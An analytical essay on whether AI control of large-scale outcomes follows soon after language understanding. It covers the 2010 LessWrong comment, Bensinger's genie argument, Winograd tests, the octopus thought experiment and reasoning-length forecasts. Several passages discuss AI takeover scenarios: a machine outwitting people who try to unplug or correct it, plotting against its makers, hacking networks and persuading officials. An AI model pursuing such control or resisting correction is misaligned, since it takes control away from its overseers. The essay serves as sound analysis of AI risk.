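# From understanding language to controlling large-scale outcomes: how large is the step for AI?

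## The claim and where it came from

The small-step claim is that large-scale control is only modestly harder for an AI than full language understanding. Full language understanding means grasping the stated and implied meaning of a text on any subject as well as a competent adult does. Large-scale control means bringing about chosen outcomes for a whole society, or for the world, despite opposition. People who accept the claim usually conclude that control will arrive soon after understanding. People who hold the large-step view think that a machine could understand every sentence it was given and still be far from large-scale control, because it would lack other abilities, resources, or time.

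In the early 2010s no program could understand language or control large-scale outcomes, so both sides argued mostly from analogy. Language models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, have since reached language competence, meaning human-level performance on tests of reading, dialogue and writing, regardless of how they achieve it. People still dispute whether that amounts to full understanding, and much of the argument now depends on the answer.

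### An exchange in 2010

The best-known wording comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had founded the year before. The discussion had touched on Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A sceptic wrote that machine learning was making real advances, and that a machine might someday tell foreground from background or understand an English sentence. But the sceptic thought that a superintelligence in charge of the Earth was on a completely different scale, and did not find it believable.

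A LessWrong commenter answered that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The commenter meant "modestly" in the sense that Albert Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush, and noted that Yudkowsky had made a similar point. The commenter also compared the sceptic to someone sixty years earlier who could imagine a computer playing a legal game of chess but not one beating several grandmasters at once. Chess programs had made that advance in a few decades, and the commenter doubted that going from understanding English to controlling Earth's destiny would take as long.

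Yudkowsky did not write the passage, though some later readers have attributed it to him. The words "EY makes a similar point" already suggest another author, and a footnote in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) confirms this. Yudkowsky quoted the sentence, replied "Well said", and added that he would try to remember it as a tagline. This offhand endorsement is weaker evidence of a considered forecast than an essay would be, and a weak basis for judging him, favorably or unfavorably.

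The Einstein comparison only works on a much longer scale of intelligence than the everyday one, which puts a great physicist far above nearly everyone. The commenter's scale had simple animals near the bottom and minds far beyond ours near the top, so any two adult humans were almost level. But Bush and Einstein are an awkward pair for this purpose, because Bush had more control over the Earth's destiny. That fits the view that power comes from offices and allies as much as from intelligence.

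### Why the distance mattered

Three years later, the distance between the two abilities became important in a dispute over whether an AI could be clever enough to be dangerous and yet fail to do what its makers meant. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had attacked a scenario then popular among people worried about AI. Programmers tell a superintelligent machine to make humans happy, and it puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore argued that a machine unable to tell human happiness from a drip would misunderstand most other subtle matters too, and so would hardly be able to outwit people trying to unplug it. He concluded that AIs this dumb do not threaten anyone's existence.

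He later complained that opponents had reduced this to the slogan "too dumb to understand 'be friendly', so too dumb to be dangerous". He said his point was about coherence, because the scenario needs a system that behaves absurdly in one domain and brilliantly in all the others, and nobody had explained why the absurdity should stay in that one domain.

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, replied that understanding a wish is different from caring about it. A superintelligent genie would know what the wisher meant, probably better than the wisher did, but it would still act on whatever goal its programmers had written into it. If that goal did not include doing what the programmers really meant, discovering that they had meant something else would not change the genie's behaviour.

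Bensinger argues that programmers cannot solve the problem by telling the machine to do what we mean and letting it work out the details, because it would understand them too late. In his account, programmers write the goals of an early system, a "seed", which then improves itself until it becomes the superintelligence. When they need help stating what they want, no machine understands them well enough to give it. By the time one does, it already has its goals and nobody can safely correct it.

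That answer depends entirely on the two moments being close together. If the first machine that understood instructions came thirty years before the first that could take over, programmers would have those years to use the earlier machine to spell out and test what they wanted from the later one. That would remove the timing problem, though programmers might waste the opportunity, and a correct description of a goal from one machine would still not give another machine that goal.

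Bensinger said he was assuming a short interval. A commenter objected that an AI needs far more intelligence to know how to make itself safe than to do harm. Bensinger agreed, but said he had linked the two abilities because he expected any system with either one to have already gone through very rapid self-improvement, so both would appear at about the same time on a human timescale.

Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of these arguments, disputed this point. He said each generation of software had been better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it, and he asked why that trend would end in a machine that understood people superbly but was catastrophically bad at doing what they meant. He thought this could happen only through a sudden leap from narrow programs to a self-improving seed AI. He wrote that he would agree with Bensinger about the risk if he believed in such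 a leap, but he did not. One reply was that ordinary software does not have its users' wishes as a goal, so Kruel had no trend to extend. That seems fair, but it does not address his objection to the leap.

Someone else suggested a middle course of using an AI that roughly follows its users' intentions, and does not improve too fast, to work out how to control stronger ones. Bensinger, answering a different comment in the same discussion, said that weak systems are safe to consult but may not be able to find the right answer, while systems strong enough to find it are dangerous to ask. The size of the step matters again for this plan, because it affects how much room there is between systems too weak to help and systems too strong to trust.

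### The argument in four premises

The 2010 comment is a few sentences long and leaves most of its reasoning out. A full version needs something like this:

1. Full language understanding requires near-human general intelligence.
2. Human minds differ little from one another, compared with the range of possible minds.
3. Machine progress does not halt at the human level.
4. Intelligence modestly above the human level is enough for large-scale control.

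The conclusion is that control follows soon after understanding.

Premise 1 is that language is AI-complete, meaning that fully solving it would require human-level general intelligence. An example from Yudkowsky, which Barnett quotes for another purpose, shows why this premise is appealing. A man wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. He wanted her out alive and unhurt, but did not say so because any human listener would have known. If ordinary requests depend this much on what the listener already knows, a machine that handles all of them must know a great deal about everything.

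The premise that understanding requires general intelligence does not imply that a machine must understand language before it can be dangerous. Bensinger thought that programming skill might be enough to set off self-improvement, and a good programmer can be a poor judge of people. On his view, a machine could become powerful before it had full understanding, and then its language ability would be no use as a warning sign.

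Language models are the most direct challenge to premise 1. If GPT-4 fully understands English, then full understanding doesn't require near-human ability at everything else, and the premise is false. A defender can coherently reply that GPT-4 is competent with language but doesn't fully understand it. But if the only accepted proof of full understanding is near-human ability at everything else, nobody will be able to identify the earlier landmark until the machine has nearly reached the later one, and the claim will no longer be a useful forecast.

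The comment uses Einstein and Bush to support premise 2, and chess to support premise 3. Neither comparison supports premise 4, that enough intelligence brings control. A program that beats grandmasters has shown only that it can win at chess, and Einstein never came close to ruling anything. The comment simply assumes premise 4, which is odd, because the sceptic in 2010 would have been less likely to grant it than any other premise.

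The word "modestly" is also ambiguous. On a scale so long that Einstein and Bush nearly coincide, "modestly above human" could mean a hundred times the distance between them. A mind that far ahead of us might well be able to take control, so premise 4 looks plausible. But most of the distance a machine would have to cover then lies above the human range, so the narrowness of that range tells us little about how long the machine would take. If "modestly" means "a little past Einstein", the distance is short, but premise 4 becomes hard to believe because the cleverest people in history have mostly not been the most powerful. The argument works only if there is a single meaning of "modestly" under which the distance is short and the resulting mind could still take control. There may be one, but the comparison between Einstein and Bush does not supply it.

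The premises also don't specify how fast progress will be. Under premise 3, progress continues past the human level, but it could become very slow. The conclusion "soon" requires the further assumption that the pace roughly holds. The commenter based that assumption on the history of chess programs, and Bensinger based it on self-improvement.

### Three senses of "small step"

People who say that the step is small may mean any of three things:

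- **Little extra difficulty.** Control demands only slightly more ability than understanding does, on some scale of ability.
- **Few extra ideas, or little extra computing.** Developers who have built a machine that understands language need to add little to get one capable of control.
- **Few years.** The calendar time between the two is short.

A task's difficulty does not determine what developers must add to their systems or how long the work will take. A task might require only slightly more ability and no new idea, yet need ten thousand times the computing, which could mean decades of building chips and power stations. A much harder task might be solved within five years because investors put a lot of money into it. The 2010 comment starts with difficulty ("modestly harder") and ends with time (the chess comparison), without specifying what developers would have to add in between.

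Only the claim about years can be proven wrong by a particular date, and the original version is looser than people tend to remember. The commenter doubted that the step would take as long as the few decades chess had taken. Even counting from GPT-4 in 2023, nobody could call that wrong before the 2040s. Bensinger's version, that both abilities would arrive at practically the same moment, is far stronger, and it has already failed if GPT-4 counts as full understanding.

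None of the three senses covers when machines would first understand language, so someone could think the step is tiny but won't begin for a long time. In the 2013 discussion, Bensinger said he would not be shocked if a self-improving general AI took more than a century to build.

### The 2023 rereading

People began quoting the old sentence again because of an argument about what MIRI's writers had predicted. Barnett said they had treated value identification as a hard problem in its own right, though he stressed that he was not accusing them of thinking that AIs would fail to understand human values. He defined value identification as producing an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person would. He argued that GPT-4 was already close to doing this, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer that they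 could inspect. He granted that this did not make an AI care about the answer. He summarised MIRI's position as holding that getting an AI to care had always been the hard part and that critics had misread the argument.

The 2010 line appears in a footnote where Barnett guesses why specifying goals had looked so difficult. He suggests that MIRI's writers expected machines to understand language only just before they reached general intelligence. That would be too late for the understanding to help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

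Other readers then disagreed about what the line proved. One took it as evidence that Yudkowsky had considered machines' failure to understand human concepts a major part of the alignment problem. Another was baffled by this, since a mistaken forecast about language technology is not a theory of what makes alignment hard. A commenter read the sentence alongside its chess comparison and concluded that it was about how soon superintelligence would follow language understanding, not about alignment.

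The timing reading is better because the passage never mentions goals or values, and its chess comparison is about how long something took. But this reading weakens Barnett's guess less than it may seem to, because the guess depends only on a belief about timing. As Bensinger reasoned in 2013, anyone who expects understanding and power to arrive almost together will also expect no help from machines that understand but are not yet powerful.

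The firmest evidence in the dispute is Bensinger's admission, quoted in the same footnote, that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general scientific ability. He counted this as a reason to revise some of their models of AI. The admission bears on premise 1 because language ability, at least of the kind GPT-4 has, turned out to need less general intelligence than they had supposed. It is not evidence about whether a machine slightly better than us at everything could take control.

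## How much general intelligence understanding language requires

Bensinger was surprised by GPT-3 and GPT-4 because he had assumed, as many computer scientists once did, that a machine would need most of the abilities of a mind to handle language well. Those computer scientists called problems of this kind "AI-complete", by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in complexity theory. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and likewise solving one AI-complete problem would mean solving artificial intelligence.

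The analogy is loose, because nobody has proved anything of the sort about language. There is an informal argument, but it assumes that dealing with a question includes answering it. Sentences can pose any problem that people can state, so a machine that dealt properly with every sentence would also have to deal with "What is the best move in this position?" and "How do we win this war?" Yet a person can understand a request to prove a famous conjecture and have no idea where to begin. So premise 1, that full language understanding requires near-human general intelligence, has to rest on how much a listener must know just to work out what a speaker meant.

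### A pronoun that needs knowledge of the world

The standard illustration comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers naturally take "they" to be the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take "they" to be the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so it can't determine which group "they" refers to.

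Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) spell out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* what knowledge from outside the sentence a reader seems to use instead. A council that fears a violent march has a reason to refuse the permit, whereas the marchers' own fear of violence would rarely give it one. The council also has a reason to refuse if the marchers advocate violence, but not if it advocates violence itself. Stereotypes about councils and protesters probably help too.

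In 2010, the year of the LessWrong exchange, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed turning such pairs into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. The examiner picks one sentence of a pair at random and asks which noun the pronoun refers to. The two sentences differ by only a word or two but have opposite answers, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets only one of them right and scores 50% on average. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association could solve, such as one in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

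The pairs drew on many kinds of knowledge. One requires knowing that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase if the trophy is too large or the suitcase too small. In another, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader must decide who is "hurt" and who is "ungrateful". Each item needs only a little common sense. But in a small-scale version of premise 1, the designers, two of whom are Kocijan's co-authors, believed that a system able to reason with such knowledge would know a great deal more and have ways of acquiring the rest.

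### How machines passed the tests

At a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no system did much better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues report scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on the standard set of 273 sentences. The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on problems like those in the test. Whether 90% is human-level is arguable. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes it as human-like accuracy, but the test's designers wanted a score close to 100% before anyone made that claim.

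The designers concluded that their test had been a poor measure of common sense, not that machines had acquired it, and they name the people who had warned them. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract engineers with ultra-clever brute-force techniques and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could solve it given the right resources. The first system to do much better than chance came from a graduate student, Vid Kocijan.

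The same result may also mean that the machines found no trick, and that learning the relevant knowledge from text took less general intelligence than anyone had supposed. The test did have weaknesses. Nobody could say exactly which pairs word association would solve, since that depends on whose text one counts, and Davis, who wrote most of the pairs, could write only about three an hour. But a trick that works on one narrow test should fail on others, and the machines went on to do well on other tests too.

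SuperGLUE, a benchmark from 2019, combined eight language tasks, including Winograd sentences, and used the average score of ordinary people as the standard. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3, compared with 89.8 for humans. DeBERTa was trained further for each task, while GPT-4, released in March 2023, mostly did without such training. GPT-4 also held conversations, wrote essays, summarised documents and, according to OpenAI, passed a simulated bar examination. AI therefore became competent at language sometime between 2019 and 2023, depending on how broad that competence must be, with 2023 the safer date.

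Once models score as well as people on a test, a further gain means little, so researchers have moved on from all of these tests to postgraduate exam questions, research mathematics, work inside real software projects and the length of task that an AI agent can finish alone. Some had proposed to save the Winograd test by making the machine explain its answers. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* points out that providing a list of explanations to choose from makes the questions even harder to write, and that free explanations are harder to mark. Chatbots now explain their answers at length without being asked, but someone who doubted that a correct answer showed understanding can doubt a fluent explanation for the same reason.

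### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) turned that distrust into an argument of principle in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. The debate had begun in 2018 with a blog post, a response and a very long Twitter thread, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts.

The argument in "Climbing towards NLU" depends heavily on its definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, written as M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker is trying to get across. To understand is to recover i from e. When somebody says "Open the window!", the listener understands by working out that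 the speaker wants a particular window open. Under these definitions, training text contains a great many expressions but none of the intents behind them.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and starts with no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies very well. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to answer similar-looking messages. A may accept this, but she supplies the meaning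 herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be unable to help. When they tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller argue that a learner that sees only text has no access to meaning, and they predict that this lack will sooner or later show in its behaviour. People keep saying new things about a changing world, they reason, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This prediction now looks wrong, because chatbots since GPT-4 routinely give sensible answers to requests that nobody has made before, including requests about home-made catapults. Bender and Koller also recommended judging systems across many tasks and described SuperGLUE as a good step in that direction.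 DeBERTa passed SuperGLUE's human baseline within a year.

The claim about meaning is harder to refute, partly because present models are no longer much like the octopus. Bender and Koller granted that a system might learn meaning if its data included something besides form. They mentioned unit tests, which record what a piece of code should output for a given input, and photographs paired with text. Developers now train models on images, on people's ratings of the models' answers, and on whether the models' code runs. A current chatbot could therefore understand English in Bender and Koller's sense even if their argument about text-only learners is sound.

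Other replies question whether text contains as little information about the world as they suppose. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. One participant suggested that a large enough body of text contains natural experiments from which a model could work out what causes what, much as economists do with data from outside the laboratory. Another noted that linguists and philosophers disagree about whether meaning lies in a link to the outside world or in the relations between expressions. On the second view, the octopus had been studying meaning. Others saw little point in the question, because people do many things with poor understanding. Their example was a player who had won the French Scrabble championships without speaking French.

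Language researchers were split on whether models could understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed them in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in recent years, about 5% of all researchers who met that standard. Of these, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing, and 67% agreed for models that also learn from images or other kinds of input. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle.

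The 51% agreed that some possible text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense, which doesn't mean they thought GPT-4 did. The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined, and understanding in a non-trivial sense is a much lower bar than grasping any text as well as a competent adult. The result also depends on the sample, since 58% of respondents were from the United States, where 61% accepted the text-only claim, compared with 31% in Europe.

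Whether an AI really understands language matters to the small-step claim only if a lack of understanding would stop it from doing something. Suppose the octopus could talk A through building a weapon, and could handle every other request equally well. A would be just as safe from the bear whether or not the octopus understood her, and an octopus that wanted the islands for itself would be just as dangerous.

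### What language models may have skipped

The main objection to the small-step claim is that a system that understands language still cannot do many other things. People who are fluent in a language can also plan, check their own reasoning and learn from experience, because children develop these abilities together with language. Language models learned from text that people had already written, so they may have become competent with language without developing some of the abilities needed to control large-scale outcomes. If so, their competence is little evidence of how close they are to having those abilities.

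In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), Rafael Harth makes this objection more specific by dividing intellectual work between two parts of the brain. A thought generator unconsciously produces the ideas that pop into one's head. A thought assessor works deliberately, as when somebody mulls over an idea and slowly realises that it was worse than it seemed. On his account, language models have a generator but no specialised assessor, so they resemble a clever and very well-read person who always blurts out the first thing that comes to mind. He grants that they went from subhuman to superhuman at blurting in a few years.

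Kocijan and colleagues stress that people resolve the pronouns in the Winograd test automatically, before they notice any ambiguity. If Harth is right, the test therefore measured only the generator, which would explain why AI systems passed it so early. Most tests of ordinary reading probably also measure only the generator, because people understand sentences without stopping to think.

The assessor is useful in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones and nobody can guess the answer in one go. Harth's example is a puzzle about seven cards in a circle, each with a number on it. Four adjacent cards each have two neighbours with the same number, and the other three have neighbours with different numbers. The task is to work out what the numbers could be.

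If the cards are labelled 1 to 7 and cards 2 to 5 are the four with matching neighbours, then card 1 equals card 3, 2 equals 4, 3 equals 5, and 4 equals 6. The first six cards can therefore alternate, 0-1-0-1-0-1. Card 7 must differ from card 2, or card 1 would also have matching neighbours, and from card 5, or card 6 would. It therefore needs a third number, and 0-1-0-1-0-1-2 works.

In April 2023 GPT-4 guessed immediately and got this wrong. After an update in June it wrote out a chain of reasoning, which occasionally reached the right answer. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were writing out a chain, checking the conclusion and trying again if it failed. Harth accepts that this is real sequential reasoning. But he estimates that the models can manage only about four steps that each depend on the one before, a figure he admits is a guess, while people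 can keep making progress on a problem for as long as they have time. Hard research takes very long chains of reasoning, and so would any plot by an AI against its makers. He therefore expected general AI to take more than ten more years, perhaps fifteen.

He also separates kinds of reasoning by difficulty. The card puzzle is easy in one respect, because anyone can check a proposed answer. It is much harder to check whether a quiet bishop move will help later in a chess game, or whether a research direction is good. He thinks the hardest kind is inventing a concept that makes a problem easier to think about, as somebody once did by grouping many different molecules as dietary fibre. People are poor at long chains of reasoning, so they pack hundreds of steps into a single concept. A language model can write a two-line proof in advanced algebra because mathematicians have already packed the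 other steps into the terms the proof uses. A commenter on Harth's post described human knowledge as a tower of concepts resting on earlier concepts, which people built and then handed to language models ready-made.

The idea that the brain produces and judges thoughts by different processes predates Harth, who refers readers to Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how an AI built on the brain's principles would behave. Byrnes thinks the cortex is a large, fairly uniform learning system, and that older, smaller parts of the brain signal whether a thought is worth keeping. He expects the most dangerous AI to work in roughly this way, and to come from a new line of research rather than from larger language models. His view supports the objection because it implies that GPT-4's competence is almost irrelevant to how close AI is to controlling large-scale outcomes.

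Yet Byrnes's view is compatible with the step being small. He has argued that once somebody finds the right brain-like algorithm, very little further research will be needed to get from its first impressive results to ability far above ours. A machine of that kind might become able to outwit everyone soon after it begins to understand English. The 2010 sentence would then be right about whatever replaces language models, though wrong about language models themselves.

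Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another writer on AI risk, also thinks something large is missing, but he doesn't tie it to parts of the brain. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that we seem to lack some important ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability or gradient descent, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors. He argues that such ideas depend on a few exceptional thinkers and often have to come in sequence, so extra money and chips do little to speed them up. He gives a 3% to 10% chance of general AI in the next ten to fifteen years and a median of around 2075, though he doesn't ask readers to take the numbers very seriously.

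When a person talks sensibly about some branch of mathematics, we infer that they could recognise the same structure in a new setting, alter it, and say what follows. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data. So when a model does something impressive, he wants people to conclude both that the model is more generally intelligent than they had thought and that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

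Premise 1 holds up poorly under that second adjustment. But the same adjustment should also apply to control. If conversation, translation and bar examinations turned out to need less general intelligence than the experts believed, breaking into computers, persuading officials or designing weapons may also need less. Nobody is well placed to say which abilities control requires, so a machine with large gaps in its intellect might still have enough of them.

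Another version of the objection concerns learning on the job. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. During a task, the only things that change inside the model are temporary values, called activations, that it computes from the text it is given. A person who spends a year building a company manages differently by the end, but a model would be the same apart from any notes it had kept. Large-scale control presumably takes long campaigns against opponents who adapt, so this looks like a serious handicap.

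Neither of the two sceptics bases much of his argument on the fact that a model's weights are fixed. Harth mentions it but calls it more of a detail. Benson-Tilsen thinks that continual training of the present kind wouldn't help, since a model would slowly learn mostly what was in the new data and still not reshape its concepts the way people do. He distrusts claims that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play. Self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself, produced superhuman players of board games, but he sees it as a limited version of the play through which children learn. If he is right, engineers could give models a lasting memory without closing the main gap. But an AI may not need to learn as people do to campaign for control, since copious notes and retraining every few months might be enough.

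### Whether training is closing the gap

One reply is that AI companies have noticed all this and are training for it. The reasoning models of 2025 learned to produce long chains of thought largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training process checks the final answers and reinforces the reasoning that led to correct ones. If dropping a bad line of thought or splitting a problem into parts makes a right answer more likely, training will reinforce those habits without anyone having to design an assessor.

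Several people made this argument in the discussion under Harth's post. One doubted that there was a big difference between reasoning for three steps and reasoning for a thousand. Another couldn't see why the assessor should take a decade when the other abilities had not, once companies with billions to spend had identified it as the barrier. Harth answered that the estimate depends on the starting date. AI research began in 1956, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came 61 years later. Counting from 1956 would suggest that an assessor might take about as long. He didn't think 1956 was the right starting date, but he also rejected 2019, when, he said, AI first somewhat resembled general intelligence.

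They traced part of the disagreement to the brain. Harth believes that it has a lot of specialised machinery for assessing thoughts, which suggests that the ability is hard to get. One of his opponents believes that the cortex is mostly uniform and that the specialised machinery is slight. Both cite Byrnes, and each can find support in his picture because it includes both a uniform cortex and separate structures that steer it. How much engineering those structures represent is an open question in neuroscience, and it seems a weak basis for a forecast.

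Another part of the disagreement could be measured. One commenter expected the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human, to double every four to six months. Harth expected no steady doubling. He thought the difficulty would grow exponentially with the length of the argument, so models might gain one more reliable step every so many months. On this he has been wrong so far. METR, which measures these time horizons, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute gave a figure of about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

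Harth can still point out, as he did at the time about other benchmarks, that nearly all such tests consist of problems whose answers somebody can check, the easiest of his categories. Reinforcement learning has supplied much of what he thought was missing, but most clearly where there was a right answer to reward. Its effect is less clear where there isn't one, because we don't know how much the habits of checking that a model acquires on mathematics carry over to strategy or philosophy.

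How much this matters depends on which kinds of problem controlling large-scale outcomes involves. Some have results that are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer network or making money, and a model could practise these many times. Winning and keeping an army's loyalty is harder to practise, because the result comes late and there are few second attempts. A model could therefore become very good at the checkable problems while remaining mediocre at the rest.

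Harth's model can even support the small-step claim. Another commenter observed that if models have far more generating ability than they can use, any progress on assessment should bring steep gains. The step would then be small, but only if measured from when assessment starts to work rather than from when models become competent at language. Harth allowed that sequential reasoning might turn out to be a single trick, and thought that two or three years, ending in 2027 or 2028, might mostly settle the question.

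### Which kind of understanding starts the clock

All of this leaves anyone who wants to assess the 2010 sentence with a choice about what "understanding a sentence in English" means.

Suppose understanding language means understanding it fully. A reader would then have to grasp everything implied by texts on any subject, including contracts, diplomatic notes and papers in theoretical physics, which requires following long arguments and noticing when they fail. On this reading premise 1 could well be true. But an AI that understood language this well would already have covered much of the distance to control, so the step is small partly by definition. Some distance would remain, because billions of competent adults understand what they read and control very little. The remaining step is from such an adult to a mind that could take over. It is also hard to tell whether machines already have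 full language understanding, since most of the researchers in the 2022 survey doubted that a text-only test could show it.

Suppose instead that it means language competence. Then the starting point can be dated to 2023 or a few years earlier, and events can count for or against the claim. But premise 1 doesn't hold for competence, because machines became competent with gaps in their abilities that equally fluent people don't have. The step now includes closing whichever of those gaps matter for control, as well as getting from the abilities of a competent adult to those of a mind that could take over. The step may still be short, since reinforcement learning has advanced quickly since 2024 and some of the gaps may not matter, but the argument from language no longer gives any reason to think it is.

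Arguments about this step go wrong when they use "understanding" to mean competence in one place and full understanding in another. For example, someone might reason that machines now understand English, that understanding takes nearly human intelligence, and that control must therefore be close. The first statement refers to competence, but the second refers to full understanding. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake by concluding that the step is huge because machines have understood English for years and control nothing. This doesn't refute a defender who meant full understanding, because that defender never counted machines as having understood English since 2023.

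Harth's account suggests a more useful starting point than either, which is when models can reason reliably through long chains of steps that nobody can check for them. This ability is much closer to what control requires than reading comprehension is, and people could in principle look for it before any machine was able to take over. They would need tests for it, but those tests would be hard to mark because nobody could check the reasoning.

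## What controlling large-scale outcomes means

"Controlling Earth's destiny" is as vague as "understanding a sentence in English". It could mean running a world government, winning a war, or merely doing something that changes history, and a machine might be close to doing one of these and far from doing the others.

### Optimisation power

Two years before the LessWrong exchange, Yudkowsky had proposed a general measure of how much an agent achieves, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). A capable agent brings about things that it wants and that would otherwise be unlikely, and he wanted to put a number on how unlikely. To get the number, list the possible outcomes and rank them by how much the agent prefers them. Then find the share of outcomes that are at least as good, on the agent's ranking, as the one it achieved. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

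optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each extra bit means that the agent has hit a target half the size.

Suppose an agent wants all ten members of a committee to vote yes. Their votes can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and only one of these is unanimous approval, so an agent that achieves it scores 10 bits. If one member votes no, 11 of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as the result (unanimous approval and the ten equally good combinations with one no vote), and the score drops to about 6.5 bits.

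A single result can be luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 16 million has hit a 24-bit target without any skill. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore proposed averaging the score over all the outcomes one would expect from the agent. For the small-step claim, too, the useful measure is how small a target an agent can hit reliably.

### What the number leaves out

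The 10 bits come from treating all 1,024 combinations of votes as equally likely. If we count only the number of yes votes, from zero to ten, and treat those eleven outcomes as equally likely, unanimity corresponds to about 3.5 bits. If each member would independently have voted yes with 90% probability, unanimity had a 35% chance without the agent's help and corresponds to only about 1.5 bits.

Yudkowsky's definition compares the outcome with what would have been likely without optimisation. That baseline is hard to estimate even for a committee. For the Earth's future, someone would have to estimate the probability of each way a century could go if nobody were steering, and no one can do that. Yudkowsky admitted that exact figures can't be calculated for most real problems, and he offered the measure as a conceptual standard. We can't use it to calculate how many more bits control takes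 than understanding.

A narrow target can also be an easy one. A commenter compared two ways of writing a string of ten million ones and zeros. The first job is to write a string in which no two neighbouring digits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a beginner could program it in a minute. The second is to write a string that plays as a pleasant song when opened as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the job is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first job looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that it would be harder than the second for a machine that tried strings at random. He is right about the random machine, but his reply implies that the measure doesn't track how hard a job is for any particular agent.

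The measure also ignores side effects. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score about one bit. Another commenter imagined it vaporising the coin and then building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for proof that the coin was gone. It would still score about one bit, even though it had also taken control of the star's energy.

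Finally, the score depends partly on the resources the agent started with. If the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he can achieve far more than Einstein could without being any cleverer than before. Yudkowsky accepted that intelligence and optimisation power differ for this reason, and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly how much an agent achieves with given resources across many kinds of problem. But people have to agree on what counts as a resource. A commenter on *Economic definition of intelligence*, one of Yudkowsky's follow-up posts, argued that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal leaves less for another, so what counts depends on what the agent ultimately wants.

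The same AI is much closer to control if it starts with an army than if it starts on a rented server. Anyone who claims that the step to control is small should therefore specify what resources the AI starts with.

### Intelligence across many environments

Optimisation power scores one result in one situation. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a score that covered every situation. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

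They then turned this into mathematics. An environment is any game, puzzle or problem whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The agent sends it actions and receives observations and rewards, and the total reward can never exceed 1. If V(μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, then

universal intelligence = the sum over all environments of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

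Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

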